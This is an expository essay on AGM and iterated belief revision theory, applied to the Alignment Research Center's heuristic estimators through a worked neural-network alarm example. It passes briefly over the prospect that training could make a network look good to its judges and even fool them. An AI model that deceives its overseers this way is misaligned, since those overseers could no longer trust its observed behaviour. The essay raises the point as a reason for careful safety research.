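# AGM and iterated belief revision as models of updating estimates

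## What does it mean to revise an estimate when a new argument arrives?

Belief revision theory is the study of how a rational agent should change its beliefs when it learns something new. It became a distinct subject in the mid-1980s, when computer scientists working on updating databases and philosophers working on rational changes of mind turned out to share a problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) describes both origins. The classic form is the AGM theory, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. In AGM, an agent either accepts a sentence or does not, and learning means accepting a new sentence, giving up some old ones if necessary.

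Reasoning often ends in a number, such as an estimate of how often a machine will fail, and a new consideration moves that number up or down. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of making AI systems safe, want to make this kind of reasoning as exact as proof. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) called the algorithm they were looking for a "heuristic estimator". It takes a quantity and a set of arguments and returns a best guess based on those arguments. The guess may change when another argument is added.

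### A fixed number that is too expensive to compute

A neural network is a function from inputs to outputs. Training sets its weights, the numbers inside it, and once they are fixed, each input has a definite output. For a given distribution of inputs, such as all 100-bit strings with equal probability, the network's average output is a definite number, and so is the rate of any particular behaviour. The Alignment Research Center's 2025 post *Competing with sampling* starts from the case that matters most for safety, in which a second program inspects each output and returns 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The average of these values is the probability of catastrophe.

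The weights and the input distribution fully determine this number, just as arithmetic determines the trillionth digit of π. But there are about 10<sup>30</sup> strings of 100 bits, so nobody can run the network on all of them.

The usual remedy is to run it on a random sample of inputs and average the outputs. The expected squared error of that average is the variance of the output divided by the number of samples. This works well for common events, since about 10,000 samples are enough to notice that a rate is 49% and not 50%. It works poorly for rare ones. If an event happens on one input in a hundred million, a million runs will probably look the same as if it never happened. Christiano and colleagues give an extreme example, where distinguishing a probability of 2<sup>−256</sup> from one of 2<sup>−512</sup> would take about 2<sup>256</sup> samples.

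Knowing how the network works can get around this. In the Alignment Research Center's illustration, the detector flags an output only if three conditions all hold. Each holds on one input in a million, and an analysis of the network shows that they are independent, so the rate of flagged outputs is 10<sup>−18</sup>. Sampling the three conditions separately takes about three million runs, whereas sampling the flagged outputs directly would take about 10<sup>18</sup>.

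The two methods also make different assumptions about inputs that haven't been checked. Suppose a rough argument suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the network then outputs 1 on each of a hundred inputs. A sampler would estimate the average as 1. The kind of estimator the Center has in mind would give 100/2<sup>n</sup>, where n is the number of input bits. It updates only the hundred checked cases, because it has no argument connecting them to the others. If the network returns 1 everywhere, the Center believes that a short explanation of this exists, and that the estimate should go to 1 when someone supplies it.

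*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a more recent post from the Alignment Research Center, explains this strictness about evidence that would ordinarily be strong, such as a hundred hits out of a hundred. Training optimises a network's weights to look good to the people who judge it, and possibly to fool them, so good behaviour on inputs people have seen is weak evidence about its behaviour on other inputs. The estimate therefore has to rely on arguments where it would otherwise rely on samples, which makes it very important how it responds to new arguments.

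### The presumption of independence

An estimator needs a starting point for quantities it knows little about. Christiano and colleagues take theirs from mathematical practice. When the probabilities of two events A and B are known, but nothing is known about how the events are related, they estimate the probability that both happen by multiplying the two probabilities. They call this default the presumption of independence, and it no longer applies once someone notices a connection between A and B.

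Their main example, taken from the mathematician Terence Tao, is the number of twin primes, pairs of primes such as 11 and 13 that differ by 2. By the prime number theorem, a random whole number between 1 and N has a chance of about 1/ln N of being prime, and so does the number two places further on. Working out how these two events are related is extraordinarily hard, so we presume that they are independent and multiply their chances. The chance that both numbers are prime is then 1/(ln N)<sup>2</sup>, and the expected number of twin primes up to N is N/(ln N)<sup>2</sup>. For N equal to a million, that is about 5,200 pairs.

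The first correction is for division by 2. Every prime above 2 is odd, so if x is prime then x + 2 is odd as well, which doubles its chance of being prime. Division by 3 lowers the estimate. A random number has a two in three chance of not being a multiple of 3, but if x is not a multiple of 3, the chance for x + 2 is only one in two, so the estimate is multiplied by 3/4. Division by 5 multiplies it by a further 15/16, and so on through the primes. Together, these corrections multiply the first estimate by about 1.32, which brings the figure for a million to about 6,900. The actual count is 8,169, and most of the remaining gap arises because small numbers are prime more often than 1/ln N suggests.

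The expected number of pairs grows without limit as N grows. Applying the presumption again, between one pair and the next, therefore gives probability 1 to the twin prime conjecture, which says that there are infinitely many such pairs. What has been proved is much weaker. In September 2026 Weijie Su of OpenAI announced a proof, for which the model GPT-6 Astra supplied key steps, that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 186 apart. The best bound was 246 from 2014 until that summer. In an interview with 韩 (2026), *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读*, Su said that a proof for gaps of 2 was still a long way off. Proof is harder because it has to rule out every connection that anybody might have missed, while a heuristic estimate uses the connections that people have noticed so far.

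### Chance and defeasibility

Christiano and colleagues separate two ways in which such an estimate can be wrong. The first is chance. For example, the method predicts about one pair of twin primes between 10,000 and 10,100, but nobody should be surprised to find none, two or three. On the same assumptions, the probability of finding none is about 37%. The estimate already includes this uncertainty, just as a forecast for a hundred coin tosses includes the likely spread.

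The other is defeasibility, meaning that a new argument may overturn the reasoning itself. The same method applied to pairs of primes that differ by 1 gives the same estimate, N/(ln N)<sup>2</sup>, and the same probability of 1 that there are infinitely many. But one of any two neighbouring numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. The probability of 1 correctly measured the uncertainty from chance, but not how likely someone was to find a better argument.

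Their treatment of Fermat's last theorem shows how such revisions work. The theorem holds that no positive whole numbers satisfy a<sup>n</sup> + b<sup>n</sup> = c<sup>n</sup> when n is greater than 2. For fourth powers, the plain presumption of independence gives a 2.8% chance that a solution exists. Checking one small case and finding no solution lowers this to 2.3%. Any solution stays a solution when all three numbers are multiplied by the same whole number, so the search can leave out such multiples, which lowers the estimate to 1.4%. Fourth powers are denser at the lower end of the range, which raises it to 1.7%. Every fourth power leaves a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 5, which raises it to 2.2%. All of these are good arguments, but the last two moved the estimate the wrong way, because no solution exists.

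The revision is much larger for cubes. The first estimate gives a probability of 1 that a solution exists. But an algebraic identity turns any solution into a larger one, and analysis shows that every large solution arises in this way from smaller ones. So if there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the probability drops from 1 to 0.

The Alignment Research Center expects heuristic arguments to fail sometimes, but it is betting that whenever one does, there is a more sophisticated argument that accounts for the failure. Nobody has proved this in general, and the whole programme depends on it. If some failures had no explanation, further arguments could not repair the estimate.

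### What the estimator takes in and gives back

A heuristic estimator is meant to generalise a proof checker. A proof checker takes a statement and a supposed proof, and returns "true", "false" or "no verdict". It returns "no verdict" until it is given a valid proof, which settles the question. A heuristic estimator takes a statement and any number of arguments, including none, and always returns a probability. For quantities other than the truth of a statement, such as the average output of a network, it returns an expected value.

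Christiano and colleagues define the estimator to take a set of arguments rather than a single one, because any one argument is open to revision. If Alice has a reason to think a statement true and Bob has a reason to think it false, the estimator should weigh both and give one overall answer. Their paper gives an example using circuits, which are networks of simple logical operations on bits. Suppose an argument shows that a circuit outputs 1 exactly when k intermediate bits are all 1, each bit is 1 half the time, and the bits have no apparent connection. The estimate of how often the circuit outputs 1 should then be 2<sup>−k</sup>. If a further argument shows that two of those bits are almost always equal, requiring both to be 1 is barely stricter than requiring one, so the estimate should roughly double.

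That is the desired behaviour. The paper also lists conditions a good estimator should meet, and in 2022 its writers knew of no algorithm that met them all.

### An alarm with three units

The rest of the discussion uses an invented example that can be worked by hand. A network has three components, called units A, B and C, and each is active on 10% of inputs. An alarm fires on exactly those inputs that activate all three. How often does it fire?

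With no further information, the presumption of independence gives 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1% of inputs.

Now argument S arrives, in which an analysis of the weights shows that A and B are active on exactly the same inputs. They are therefore active together on 10% of inputs. There is still no known link between this pair and C, so the default applies to the pair and C, and the estimate rises tenfold to 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%.

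Then argument X arrives: B and C are never active together. The alarm needs both, so it never fires, and the estimate is 0.

Alongside the number, the agent has an opinion of the yes-or-no kind. Call it R: "the alarm fires on fewer than 1 input in 200", that is, on less than 0.5% of them. Let the agent accept R whenever its estimate is below that line. (This is a simplification, since a best guess of 0.1% leaves room for some chance that the true rate is much higher.)

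| Arguments supplied | Estimated rate at which A and B are active together | Estimated alarm rate | Does the agent accept R? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.1% | Yes |
| S | 10% | 1% | No |
| X | 1% | 0 | Yes |
| S and X | 10% | 0 | Yes |

When S comes before X, the agent holds R, drops it, and then regains it. Only the agent's set of arguments changes during this process. The network stays the same, and nobody runs it on new inputs.

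In the table, the 0 given X is proven, but the 1% given S alone is a best guess. With A and B dependent, the true rate could be anything from 0 to 10%. In this network, where S and X are both true, the true rate is 0, so S moved the estimate away from the truth even though S is true and the agent used it properly. Christiano and colleagues regard this as unavoidable. Suppose an agent estimates the sum of three unknown numbers, each either +1 or −1, at 0. A proof that one of them is +1 should raise the estimate to 1, but if the other two are −1, the sum is −1 and the earlier estimate was closer.

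### Sentences, worlds and belief sets

AGM theory works with sentences in a formal language, not with estimates. The words "not", "and", "or" and "if … then" combine these sentences into longer ones. A sentence is a logical consequence of some others if it has to be true whenever they all are. Given how the alarm works, R is a consequence of X, because if B and C are never active together, the alarm never fires, and so it fires on fewer than 1 input in 200. Neither R nor its negation is a consequence of S.

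A belief set is the collection of sentences that an agent accepts, and it includes every logical consequence of its members. An agent whose belief set contains X therefore also accepts R, and accepts "R or it is raining" because that follows from R. If a belief set contains neither a sentence nor its negation, the agent suspends judgement on that sentence. An agent can therefore drop R without coming to believe that the alarm fires on 1 input in 200 or more.

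Closure makes the agent logically omniscient, meaning that it has already drawn every conclusion that follows from what it accepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this an unrealistic idealisation, but a useful one because it keeps the logic simple. The philosopher Isaac Levi offered a less demanding interpretation, in which a belief set contains what the agent is committed to believing, whether or not the agent has worked it out.

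A belief set can be represented equivalently as the set of possible worlds in which all its members are true. A possible world is a complete way things could be, so every sentence of the language is either true or false in it. If the only basic sentences are S, X and R, there are eight combinations of true and false. The way the alarm works excludes the two in which X is true and R is false, leaving six worlds. An agent that accepts R and has no view on S or X leaves four of these open. Accepting more sentences rules out worlds, and giving up R would open the two in which R is false.

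This picture no longer includes the numerical estimate. The belief set contains R whether the agent's estimate was 0.1% or 0.4%. Only a sequence of changes to a set of accepted sentences remains, and AGM theory governs such changes through postulates about how a belief set may change when a sentence comes in. If these rules for yes-or-no beliefs describe what happens to R as S and then X arrive, four decades of theorems about belief change already apply to heuristic estimators. There is reason for doubt from the start, because S does not contradict R, yet the agent that learns S has to give up R.

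## How does the AGM theory change a belief, and what decides which beliefs go?

The theory came out of two lines of work. Carlos Alchourrón and David Makinson were studying changes to legal codes. When a legislature repeals a rule, other rules still in force may jointly imply it, so the legislature has to decide which of those to repeal as well. Peter Gärdenfors was studying how belief change relates to conditional sentences. One way to judge "if p, then q" is to suppose p, adjust one's other beliefs to fit, and see whether q is among them. The three combined this work in *On the logic of theory change*, published in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 1985. In both legal codes and belief sets, sentences imply one another, so removing one usually means removing others, and there is more than one way to choose which others to remove.

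### Expansion, contraction and revision

K stands for a belief set, and Cn(A) stands for everything that follows logically from a collection of sentences A. The symbol ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and → means "if … then".

Expansion, K + p, adds a sentence p and removes nothing, so K + p = Cn(K ∪ {p}). This works if p is compatible with K. If K contains ¬p, K + p is inconsistent, and the agent ends up believing every sentence, because in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction. Contraction, K ÷ p, gives up p and adds nothing. Revision, K ∗ p, adds p and gives up enough old beliefs to keep the result consistent.

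Logic determines the result of an expansion, but not of a contraction or a revision. In *Reasoning about Changing Information*, Blackburn, Jaspars and de Rijke give the example of an agent that believes p and p → q, and therefore q. If the agent removes only q, q follows again from what is left. It has to give up p or p → q as well, and logic doesn't favour either. In their fuller example, the agent believes that Bert is a post-doc in logic, that he lives in Amsterdam, that Amsterdam is in the Netherlands, and that all Dutch post-docs in logic are unemployed. The agent then learns that Bert has a job. Any of the four beliefs could be false. Even if the agent gives up the generalisation, it still has to decide whether to keep believing that all Dutch post-docs in logic *except Bert* are unemployed.

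Two identities connect contraction with revision. The Levi identity, named after Isaac Levi, builds a revision out of a contraction:

K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

The agent first gives up ¬p, which makes room for p, and then simply adds p. The Harper identity, named after the philosopher William Harper, goes the other way:

K ÷ p = K ∩ (K ∗ ¬p)

To give up p, the agent keeps exactly those old beliefs that it would still hold if it learned that p was false.

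Schulte (2002), in *Minimal belief change, Pareto-optimality and logical consequence*, illustrates the Levi and Harper identities with objects on a table. An agent believes that object a is on the table and object b is not, and then learns that b is there too. Under the Levi identity, the agent gives up "b is not on the table", which leaves the belief about a, and then adds the news, so it believes that both objects are on the table. Under the Harper identity, giving up "b is not on the table" keeps only what the old and revised beliefs have in common, which is again the belief about a and whatever follows from it. AGM has eight postulates for contraction and eight for revision. Huber (2013), in *Belief Revision I*, explains that the Levi identity turns any contraction that satisfies its eight postulates into a revision that satisfies the other eight, and that the Harper identity does the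 converse, so a theory of one operation is also a theory of the other.

### The eight postulates

Logic does not single out one revision, so AGM sets conditions that every rational revision should meet. Its guiding idea is minimal change, which is that an agent should give up and add only the beliefs that the new information requires.

| Postulate | In symbols | In words | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
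| 1. Closure | K ∗ p = Cn(K ∗ p) | The result is again a belief set. | Accepting some sentences but not their consequences |
| 2. Success | p ∈ K ∗ p | The agent accepts the new sentence. | Rejecting the new sentence because old beliefs tell against it |
| 3. Inclusion | K ∗ p ⊆ K + p | Revision adds nothing beyond what simple addition would. | New beliefs that do not follow from K and p together |
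| 4. Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then K + p ⊆ K ∗ p | If p does not contradict K, the agent keeps all its beliefs and adds p. | Losing a belief when the new sentence contradicts none |
| 5. Consistency | K ∗ p is inconsistent only if p is a contradiction | Any sentence that could be true leads to consistent beliefs. | Ending in contradiction after learning something possible |
| 6. Extensionality | If p and q are logically equivalent, then K ∗ p = K ∗ q | Only the content of the new sentence matters. | Reacting differently to two wordings of the same information |
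| 7. Superexpansion | K ∗ (p ∧ q) ⊆ (K ∗ p) + q | Learning p and q together brings nothing beyond revising by p and then adding q. | Extra conclusions that appear only when p and q arrive together |
| 8. Subexpansion | If ¬q ∉ K ∗ p, then (K ∗ p) + q ⊆ K ∗ (p ∧ q) | If q fits the beliefs held after learning p, learning both together keeps all of those beliefs. | Losing beliefs that survive p and that q does not contradict |

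Postulates 1 to 6 are the basic ones, and 7 and 8 are supplementary. Postulates 3 and 4 together make revision the same as expansion whenever p is compatible with K.

Suppose the agent accepts R (the alarm fires on fewer than 1 input in 200) and has no view on S (units A and B are active on exactly the same inputs). S contradicts nothing the agent believes, so Vacuity requires it to keep R after learning S, even though it should drop R given the new estimate. Vacuity has well-known counterexamples of this general kind. But we can also describe the alarm in a way that respects Vacuity, by counting the presumption of independence as a belief. The estimate of 0.1% treated A and B as unrelated, and two unrelated units that are each active on 10% of inputs are not active on exactly the same ones. So suppose the agent starts out accepting ¬S and, for the same reason, ¬X, where X says that B and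 C are never active together. Its belief set K then contains ¬S, ¬X and R. S now contradicts the agent's belief in ¬S, so Vacuity no longer requires it to keep R.

Postulates 7 and 8 connect an agent's reactions to different inputs. Blackburn and colleagues derive a good deal from them. Suppose that the agent would accept q on learning p, and would accept p on learning q, where both are consistent. Then

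K ∗ p = (K ∗ p) + q = K ∗ (p ∧ q) = (K ∗ q) + p = K ∗ q.

The outer steps hold because adding a sentence that is already in the belief set changes nothing, and the inner ones follow from postulates 6, 7 and 8. So learning p and learning q must have the same effect. The postulates also imply that an agent that learns only that at least one of p and q is true must end up with K ∗ p, K ∗ q, or the beliefs that those two have in common. Given the basic postulates, this condition is equivalent to postulates 7 and 8 together.

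### Partial meet contraction

The postulates restrict the result of a revision but give no method for reaching it. The 1985 paper's main construction, partial meet contraction, provides a method. It starts from the remainders, which are the largest parts of K that do not imply the unwanted sentence.

In the alarm example, making room for S means giving up ¬S. Given what the agent believes, there are three remainders:

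- one with ¬X and the belief that R is true exactly when S is false;
- one with ¬X and R;
- one with R and the belief that S and X are either both true or both false.

Each remainder is as large as it can be, since restoring any other old belief would bring ¬S back. A selection function picks the remainders most worth keeping, and the contraction consists of the beliefs that all the selected remainders share. In the name "partial meet contraction", "meet" refers to this intersection, and "partial" means the function need not select every remainder.

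Selecting too many or too few remainders causes problems. If the agent always selects all of them, it keeps almost nothing. In the alarm example, it is left with only "if ¬S, then both ¬X and R" and what follows from it, and once it adds S, it believes only S and its logical consequences. If the agent always selects just one remainder, it ends up with an opinion on everything. Schulte's agent, for example, believes that objects a and b are on the table and has no view on c. Because it believes that a is there, it also trivially believes that if a is not there then c is, and that if a is not there then c isn't. When it learns that a is not there, it cannot keep both conditionals, but losing as little as possible means keeping one of them, so it forms a view about c without any evidence. The same happens with every other sentence.

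Alchourrón and colleagues proved that an operation satisfies the six basic postulates for contraction if and only if it is a partial meet contraction for some selection function. The most disputed of the six, recovery, requires that giving up p and then adding it back restores every old belief. A partial meet contraction also satisfies the two supplementary postulates if and only if it can be defined by a selection function that always picks the best remainders according to some transitive preference. In that case, the revision defined from it by the Levi identity satisfies all eight postulates in the table.

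### Entrenchment

Preferences among whole remainders are hard to think about. Gärdenfors proposed to start from individual sentences, with an ordering of how reluctantly the agent would give each of them up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his motive, which was that beliefs with more explanatory power, such as natural laws, should generally outlast beliefs in single facts. Write p ≤ q when p is at most as entrenched as q, and p < q when it is strictly less entrenched. Gärdenfors and Makinson require five things of such an ordering:

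- Transitivity: if p ≤ q and q ≤ r, then p ≤ r.
- Dominance: if p implies q, then p ≤ q. An agent cannot give up q and still hold p, so q cannot be the easier one to lose.
- Conjunctiveness: p ≤ p ∧ q or q ≤ p ∧ q. To give up a conjunction, the agent must give up one of its parts.
- Minimality: if K is consistent, the sentences outside K are exactly those at the bottom of the ordering.
- Maximality: only logical truths are at the top.

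The first three conditions imply that any two sentences are comparable and that a conjunction is exactly as entrenched as its less entrenched part. By dominance, p ∧ q is at most as entrenched as either part, and by conjunctiveness it is at least as entrenched as one of them.

When K is contracted by p, a belief q in K survives if and only if p < p ∨ q, or p is a logical truth, which no agent can give up. The rule compares p with "p or q" because "p or q" means the same as "if not p, then q". The agent keeps q when it holds this conditional more firmly than it holds p, and so would still believe q if p turned out to be false.

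Hans Rott and Maurice Pagnucco studied the simpler rule of keeping q whenever p < q, and it has a bad consequence. Take a scholar who believes that her car is parked in front of the house and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*. Under the simpler rule, she can't give up the more entrenched of the two without losing the other, although they have nothing to do with each other. Gärdenfors and Makinson's rule lets her give up either one alone. For revision the difference disappears, and the simpler formula is enough:

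K ∗ p = Cn({q : ¬p < q} ∪ {p})

The agent keeps everything that it holds more firmly than ¬p, adds p, and draws the consequences.

In Huber's example, Sophia expects rain on Tuesday and sunshine on Wednesday, and she thinks that weather forecasts are never wrong. She then learns that the forecast predicts rain on both days, so she has to give up either her belief about Wednesday or her belief about forecasts. Both choices satisfy every postulate, and she gives up the belief she is less attached to. If that is her belief about Wednesday, she now expects rain on both days.

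Entrenchment orderings define the same class of contractions as partial meet contraction does when its selection function chooses remainders by a transitive preference.

### Plausibility orderings

Adam Grove found a third description in 1988, and it is the easiest to calculate with. It uses possible worlds instead of sentences. Grove placed a system of nested spheres around the worlds that K leaves open, with more far-fetched worlds further out. This amounts to ranking all worlds in a plausibility ordering. The ordering must be transitive and make any two worlds comparable. The most plausible worlds must be exactly those that K leaves open, and every consistent sentence must have at least one most plausible world among the worlds where it is true.

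To revise by p, the agent takes the most plausible of the worlds in which p is true and believes whatever is true in all of them. Grove proved that every plausibility ordering gives a revision that satisfies the eight postulates, and that every revision satisfying them comes from such an ordering.

Peppas and Williams (1995) set out the first half of the proof in *Constructive Modelings for Theory Change*, and most of it is short. Suppose p is compatible with K. Then p is true in some of the worlds that K leaves open. The worlds K leaves open are the most plausible of all, so those where p is true are the most plausible p-worlds, and revising K by p produces K + p. This proves postulates 3 and 4. Now suppose q is true in some of the most plausible p-worlds. Those worlds are then the most plausible ones where p and q are both true, which gives postulates 7 and 8.

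Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon gave a version of this result for languages with finitely many basic sentences. Peppas and Williams extended it to first-order logic, which adds "all" and "some". Falakh, Rudolph and Sauerwald (2021) extended it to every logic with a classical model-theoretic semantics, meaning one that defines consequence in terms of truth in models.

Peppas and Williams also prove when a plausibility ordering and an entrenchment ordering yield the same revisions. A belief p must be at most as entrenched as q exactly when some world where p is false is at least as plausible as every world where q is false. So an agent holds a belief more firmly when the most plausible worlds where it is false are less plausible.

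### The alarm, ranked

One way to rank the six possible worlds of the alarm example is this:

| Rank | World | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ¬S, ¬X, R | No special connection, and the alarm is rare |
| 1 | S, ¬X, ¬R | A and B coincide, so the alarm is not rare |
| 2 | S, ¬X, R | A and B coincide, but the alarm is rare for some other reason |
| 2 | ¬S, X, R | B and C are never active together, so the alarm never fires |
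| 3 | S, X, R | Both connections hold, so the alarm never fires |
| 3 | ¬S, ¬X, ¬R | Neither connection holds, and yet the alarm is not rare |

The ranks only order the worlds by plausibility, so a world at rank 2 is not twice as implausible as one at rank 1. The agent believes what is true at rank 0, namely ¬S, ¬X and R.

Now the agent learns S. Three worlds contain S, at ranks 1, 2 and 3. The one at rank 1 is the most plausible, so the agent believes S, ¬X and ¬R. It has replaced R with ¬R, which agrees with the estimate of 1%, twice the line of 0.5%. If it had learned X instead, the most plausible world containing X would have been the one at rank 2, with ¬S, X and R. It would have kept R, which agrees with the estimate of 0 given X alone.

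Reading the same ranking as an entrenchment ordering shows why R goes. For each belief, find the most plausible world in which it is false:

| Belief | Lowest rank at which it is false |
|---|---|
| X → R | None |
| ¬S → R | 3 |
| ¬X | 2 |
| S → ¬R | 2 |
| ¬S | 1 |
| R | 1 |

X → R is a proved fact about how the alarm works. It is true in every world, so no revision can remove it. The presumption ¬S, that A and B are independent, is among the first beliefs the agent gives up. It gives up R too, because R is no more entrenched than ¬S. The conditionals "if ¬S, then R" and "if S, then ¬R" contain the reasoning from a presumption to a conclusion about the alarm. They are more entrenched than ¬S and R, so the agent keeps them when the presumption fails.

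The Levi identity gives the same answer in two steps. The agent first gives up ¬S, and this ordering selects the first of the three remainders, which contains ¬X and the belief that R is true exactly when S is false. The agent then adds S, which yields ¬R.

All of this depends on the ranking, and the postulates permit many others. Learning S could leave open any one, two or all three of the S-worlds, so there are seven possible outcomes. The agent keeps R in three of them, suspends judgement on R in three, and accepts ¬R in one. The five worlds outside rank 0 can be ordered in 541 ways, including ties. Each order gives a different way of revising the same belief set, and all of them satisfy the eight postulates.

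The world with S and ¬R ranks ahead of the world with S and R because the estimated alarm rate given S is 1%, which is above the line. If unit C were active on only 3% of inputs, the estimate given S would be 10% × 3%, or 0.3%, which is below the line. The two worlds should then change places, and R would remain a belief after learning S. The sentences, starting beliefs and postulates would be the same in both cases. Only the numbers would differ, and they affect the AGM model only through the person who draws up the ordering.

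In their survey *From Doyle to AGM*, Almeida and Casals (2026) remark that AGM theory needs an entrenchment ordering or a selection function but gives little guidance on how to get one from users, data or expert knowledge. They add that even with these, the operations are co-NP-complete in the worst case, which makes exact revision infeasible for large applications.

### Minimal in what sense?

The usual justification for the postulates is that a rational agent changes its beliefs as little as possible. Schulte distinguishes two kinds of change, losing old beliefs and gaining new ones, and finds that they trade off against each other. Suppose an agent believes that a and b are both on the table, and learns that they are not both there. If it concludes that a is there and b isn't, it keeps its belief about a but gains a new one about b. If it concludes only that they are not both there, it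 gains nothing beyond what it was told, but loses its beliefs about both a and b.

One neutral standard is Pareto-optimality, which economists use for choices with several competing aims. A revision of K by p is Pareto-minimal if no other belief set containing p makes only some of the same changes to K. Schulte proved that K ∗ p meets this standard if and only if it contains p, contains nothing beyond K + p, and equals K when K already contains p. This requirement is very weak, because when p contradicts K, every belief set that contains p meets it.

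So all seven outcomes of learning S count as minimal changes. For example, an agent that suspends judgement on R, leaving open the S-worlds at ranks 1 and 2, avoids the new belief ¬R but loses the old belief that if S then ¬R. Neither this change nor the one in the ranked example is smaller than the other. The philosopher Hans Rott proved the same point independently in *Two Dogmas of Belief Revision* and concluded that minimal change, understood this way, cannot guide AGM revision.

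In Schulte's analysis, Inclusion is the characteristic condition of Pareto-minimal change, while Vacuity expresses a different aim, which is to avoid losing beliefs even if that means adding more. AGM applies that aim only when p is compatible with K, because applying it everywhere would lead to contradictions or to agents with an opinion on everything. If an agent accepts R, has no view on S, learns S and then believes only S, its change is Pareto-minimal but violates Vacuity. Defending Vacuity therefore requires a reason to count losing a belief as worse than gaining one. Katsuno and Mendelzon gave one, recommending that an agent avoid losses when it is collecting more information about a world that stays the same. A trained network with fixed weights is such a world, but in the alarm example the agent should lose R.

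Rott also argues against the slogan that when beliefs conflict, the least entrenched one goes. In the ranked alarm example, the agent believes ¬S and "if ¬S, then ¬X". Together these imply ¬X, so when the agent learns X it has to give up at least one of them. The conditional is more entrenched, because it is first false at rank 2 while ¬S is first false at rank 1. But ¬S is true in the most plausible world where X is true, so AGM has the agent keep ¬S and give up the conditional, contrary to the slogan. The slogan does hold when the two beliefs together are equivalent to the negation of the new sentence. Here they are stronger than ¬X, because they also imply ¬S.

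One defence of minimal change is to measure contractions, which only remove beliefs, so that of two contractions the one that keeps more is plainly the smaller change. Rott replies that this advantage doesn't carry over to revision, because once the agent adds p, the contraction that kept more old beliefs also generates more new ones, and these may be gratuitous. Another defence relies on the representation theorems, which show that every AGM revision does minimise something, since it moves to the most plausible worlds that fit the new information. *Reason maintenance and belief revision* describes the axioms in this spirit, as a way to capture conservative revision without commitment to any particular measure. That seems right as a description of the mathematics, but what is minimised is implausibility according to the agent's own ordering, and the appeal to minimal change doesn't help to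 choose that ordering.

In *Rational Belief Revision* (1991), the computer scientist Jon Doyle treats revision as an economic choice, in which the agent picks a new set of beliefs that it prefers at least as much as any other available. On this view, AGM makes three questionable assumptions. It assumes that only one revision is correct, when several may be equally good. It assumes a complete ordering of all sentences, when most real bodies of knowledge supply only partial and sometimes conflicting preferences. It also assumes that believing more is better than believing less, which is generally plausible but not always.

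One reply to the complaint about uniqueness comes from Lindström and Rabinowicz, who generalised Grove's construction so that revision becomes a relation, under which one belief set can have several equally reasonable successors. The complaint has less force for a heuristic estimator, which must return one number for each set of arguments. The demand for a complete ordering is harder to meet, because someone analysing a network may be able to say that S makes R doubtful without being able to compare every pair of worlds. Doyle's own theory accepts partial preferences, but he proved that no method of revision that combines them can satisfy all the conditions of rationality he sets for combining preferences. This result is closely related to the impossibility theorems about voting.

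## Can AGM revision handle an argument that adds no new fact?

In the ranked alarm example, the agent first believes ¬S and then receives S as if it were an outside report. But whether units A and B are active on exactly the same inputs depends only on the network's weights. Let W be a single sentence that completely describes the network, including its weights and the distribution of its inputs. In the invented network, S and X are both true, so W implies S, X and R.

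Belief sets are closed under consequence, so one that contains W also contains S, X and the sentence "the alarm never fires", however long the derivation. It can't contain ¬S without becoming inconsistent. So an agent that knows the network never presumes that A and B are independent and never arrives at the estimate of 0.1%. The dominance condition on entrenchment also makes S at least as entrenched as W, since W implies S, so an agent that holds W firmly must hold S at least as firmly.

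Suppose someone presents a valid argument for S. A consistent belief set K that already contains S does not contain ¬S, so Inclusion and Vacuity make the revision a plain expansion, K ∗ S = K + S. Since S is already in K, K + S = K.

The revision changes nothing. Each intermediate step of the argument also follows from W, so revising by the steps one at a time changes nothing either. A heuristic estimator given the same argument raises its estimate from 0.1% to 1%. Revising by the estimator's interim conclusion, ¬R, would be worse. The Success postulate would require the agent to accept ¬R, and because W implies R, the agent would have to give up W, its correct description of the network.

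Christiano and colleagues give a circuit with three input bits whose last gate outputs 1 exactly when two earlier gates disagree. Each of those two gates outputs 1 on 3/8 of the inputs, so the presumption of independence gives an estimate of (3/8)(5/8) + (5/8)(3/8) = 30/64, or about 47%, for the last gate. But the two gates share an input and agree more often than independent gates would. The circuit outputs 1 on only two of the eight inputs, 100 and 001, so the true rate is 25%. An agent with the circuit's definition in its belief set believes 25% from the start, while an estimator that treats every gate as independent stays at 47% until somebody points out how the two gates are related.

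Levi's reading of a belief set as the agent's commitments does not remove the difficulty. On that reading, the agent was committed to 25% before hearing the argument, and the argument helps it fulfil that commitment. This is a sensible account of the agent, but AGM then describes only changes in commitment, and an argument about a known network does not change the agent's commitments.

### Leaving out the weights

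The agent in the ranked example could revise by S because it did not know the weights. A defender of AGM can insist on modeling the agent as not knowing them. S is then new information, all eight postulates apply, and, given the ranking in the last section, the agent's opinion of R follows the estimate.

The omission has to be thorough, though. Suppose the agent accepts a sentence giving the weights that control A, and later one giving the weights that control B. Together they imply S, so the agent believes S as soon as it accepts the second, before anyone has argued for it. An estimator has the whole network from the beginning and still returns 0.1%.

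An agent without the weights also can't check a derivation of S, because the derivation starts from them. Success requires the agent to accept S whether or not the derivation is good, so something outside the theory has to do the checking. The agent also has the wrong kind of uncertainty, since it doesn't know which network it has, while an estimator knows its network but not what follows from it.

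### Belief bases and limited inference

A belief base is a set of sentences that the agent holds explicitly, without all their consequences. The agent also believes the consequences, but only because the base implies them, and gives up any that the base no longer implies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of two people with different bases but the same beliefs. Abe's basic beliefs are that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Bob's are that the party will support the subsidy and that Ms Smith will vote for it if and only if the party supports it. When both learn that the party will not support the subsidy, Abe still expects her to vote for it, but Bob now expects her not to.

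Unlike a belief set, a base can register an argument that adds no new fact. The bases {W} and {W, S} have the same consequences but are different bases, so adding S is a change, but it is the wrong one. An agent with either base believes S and already believed that the alarm never fires. The difference matters only if W later turns out to describe an outdated copy of the network. The agent with {W} then gives up W and loses S with it, while the agent with {W, S} can keep S even though its only ground for S is gone.

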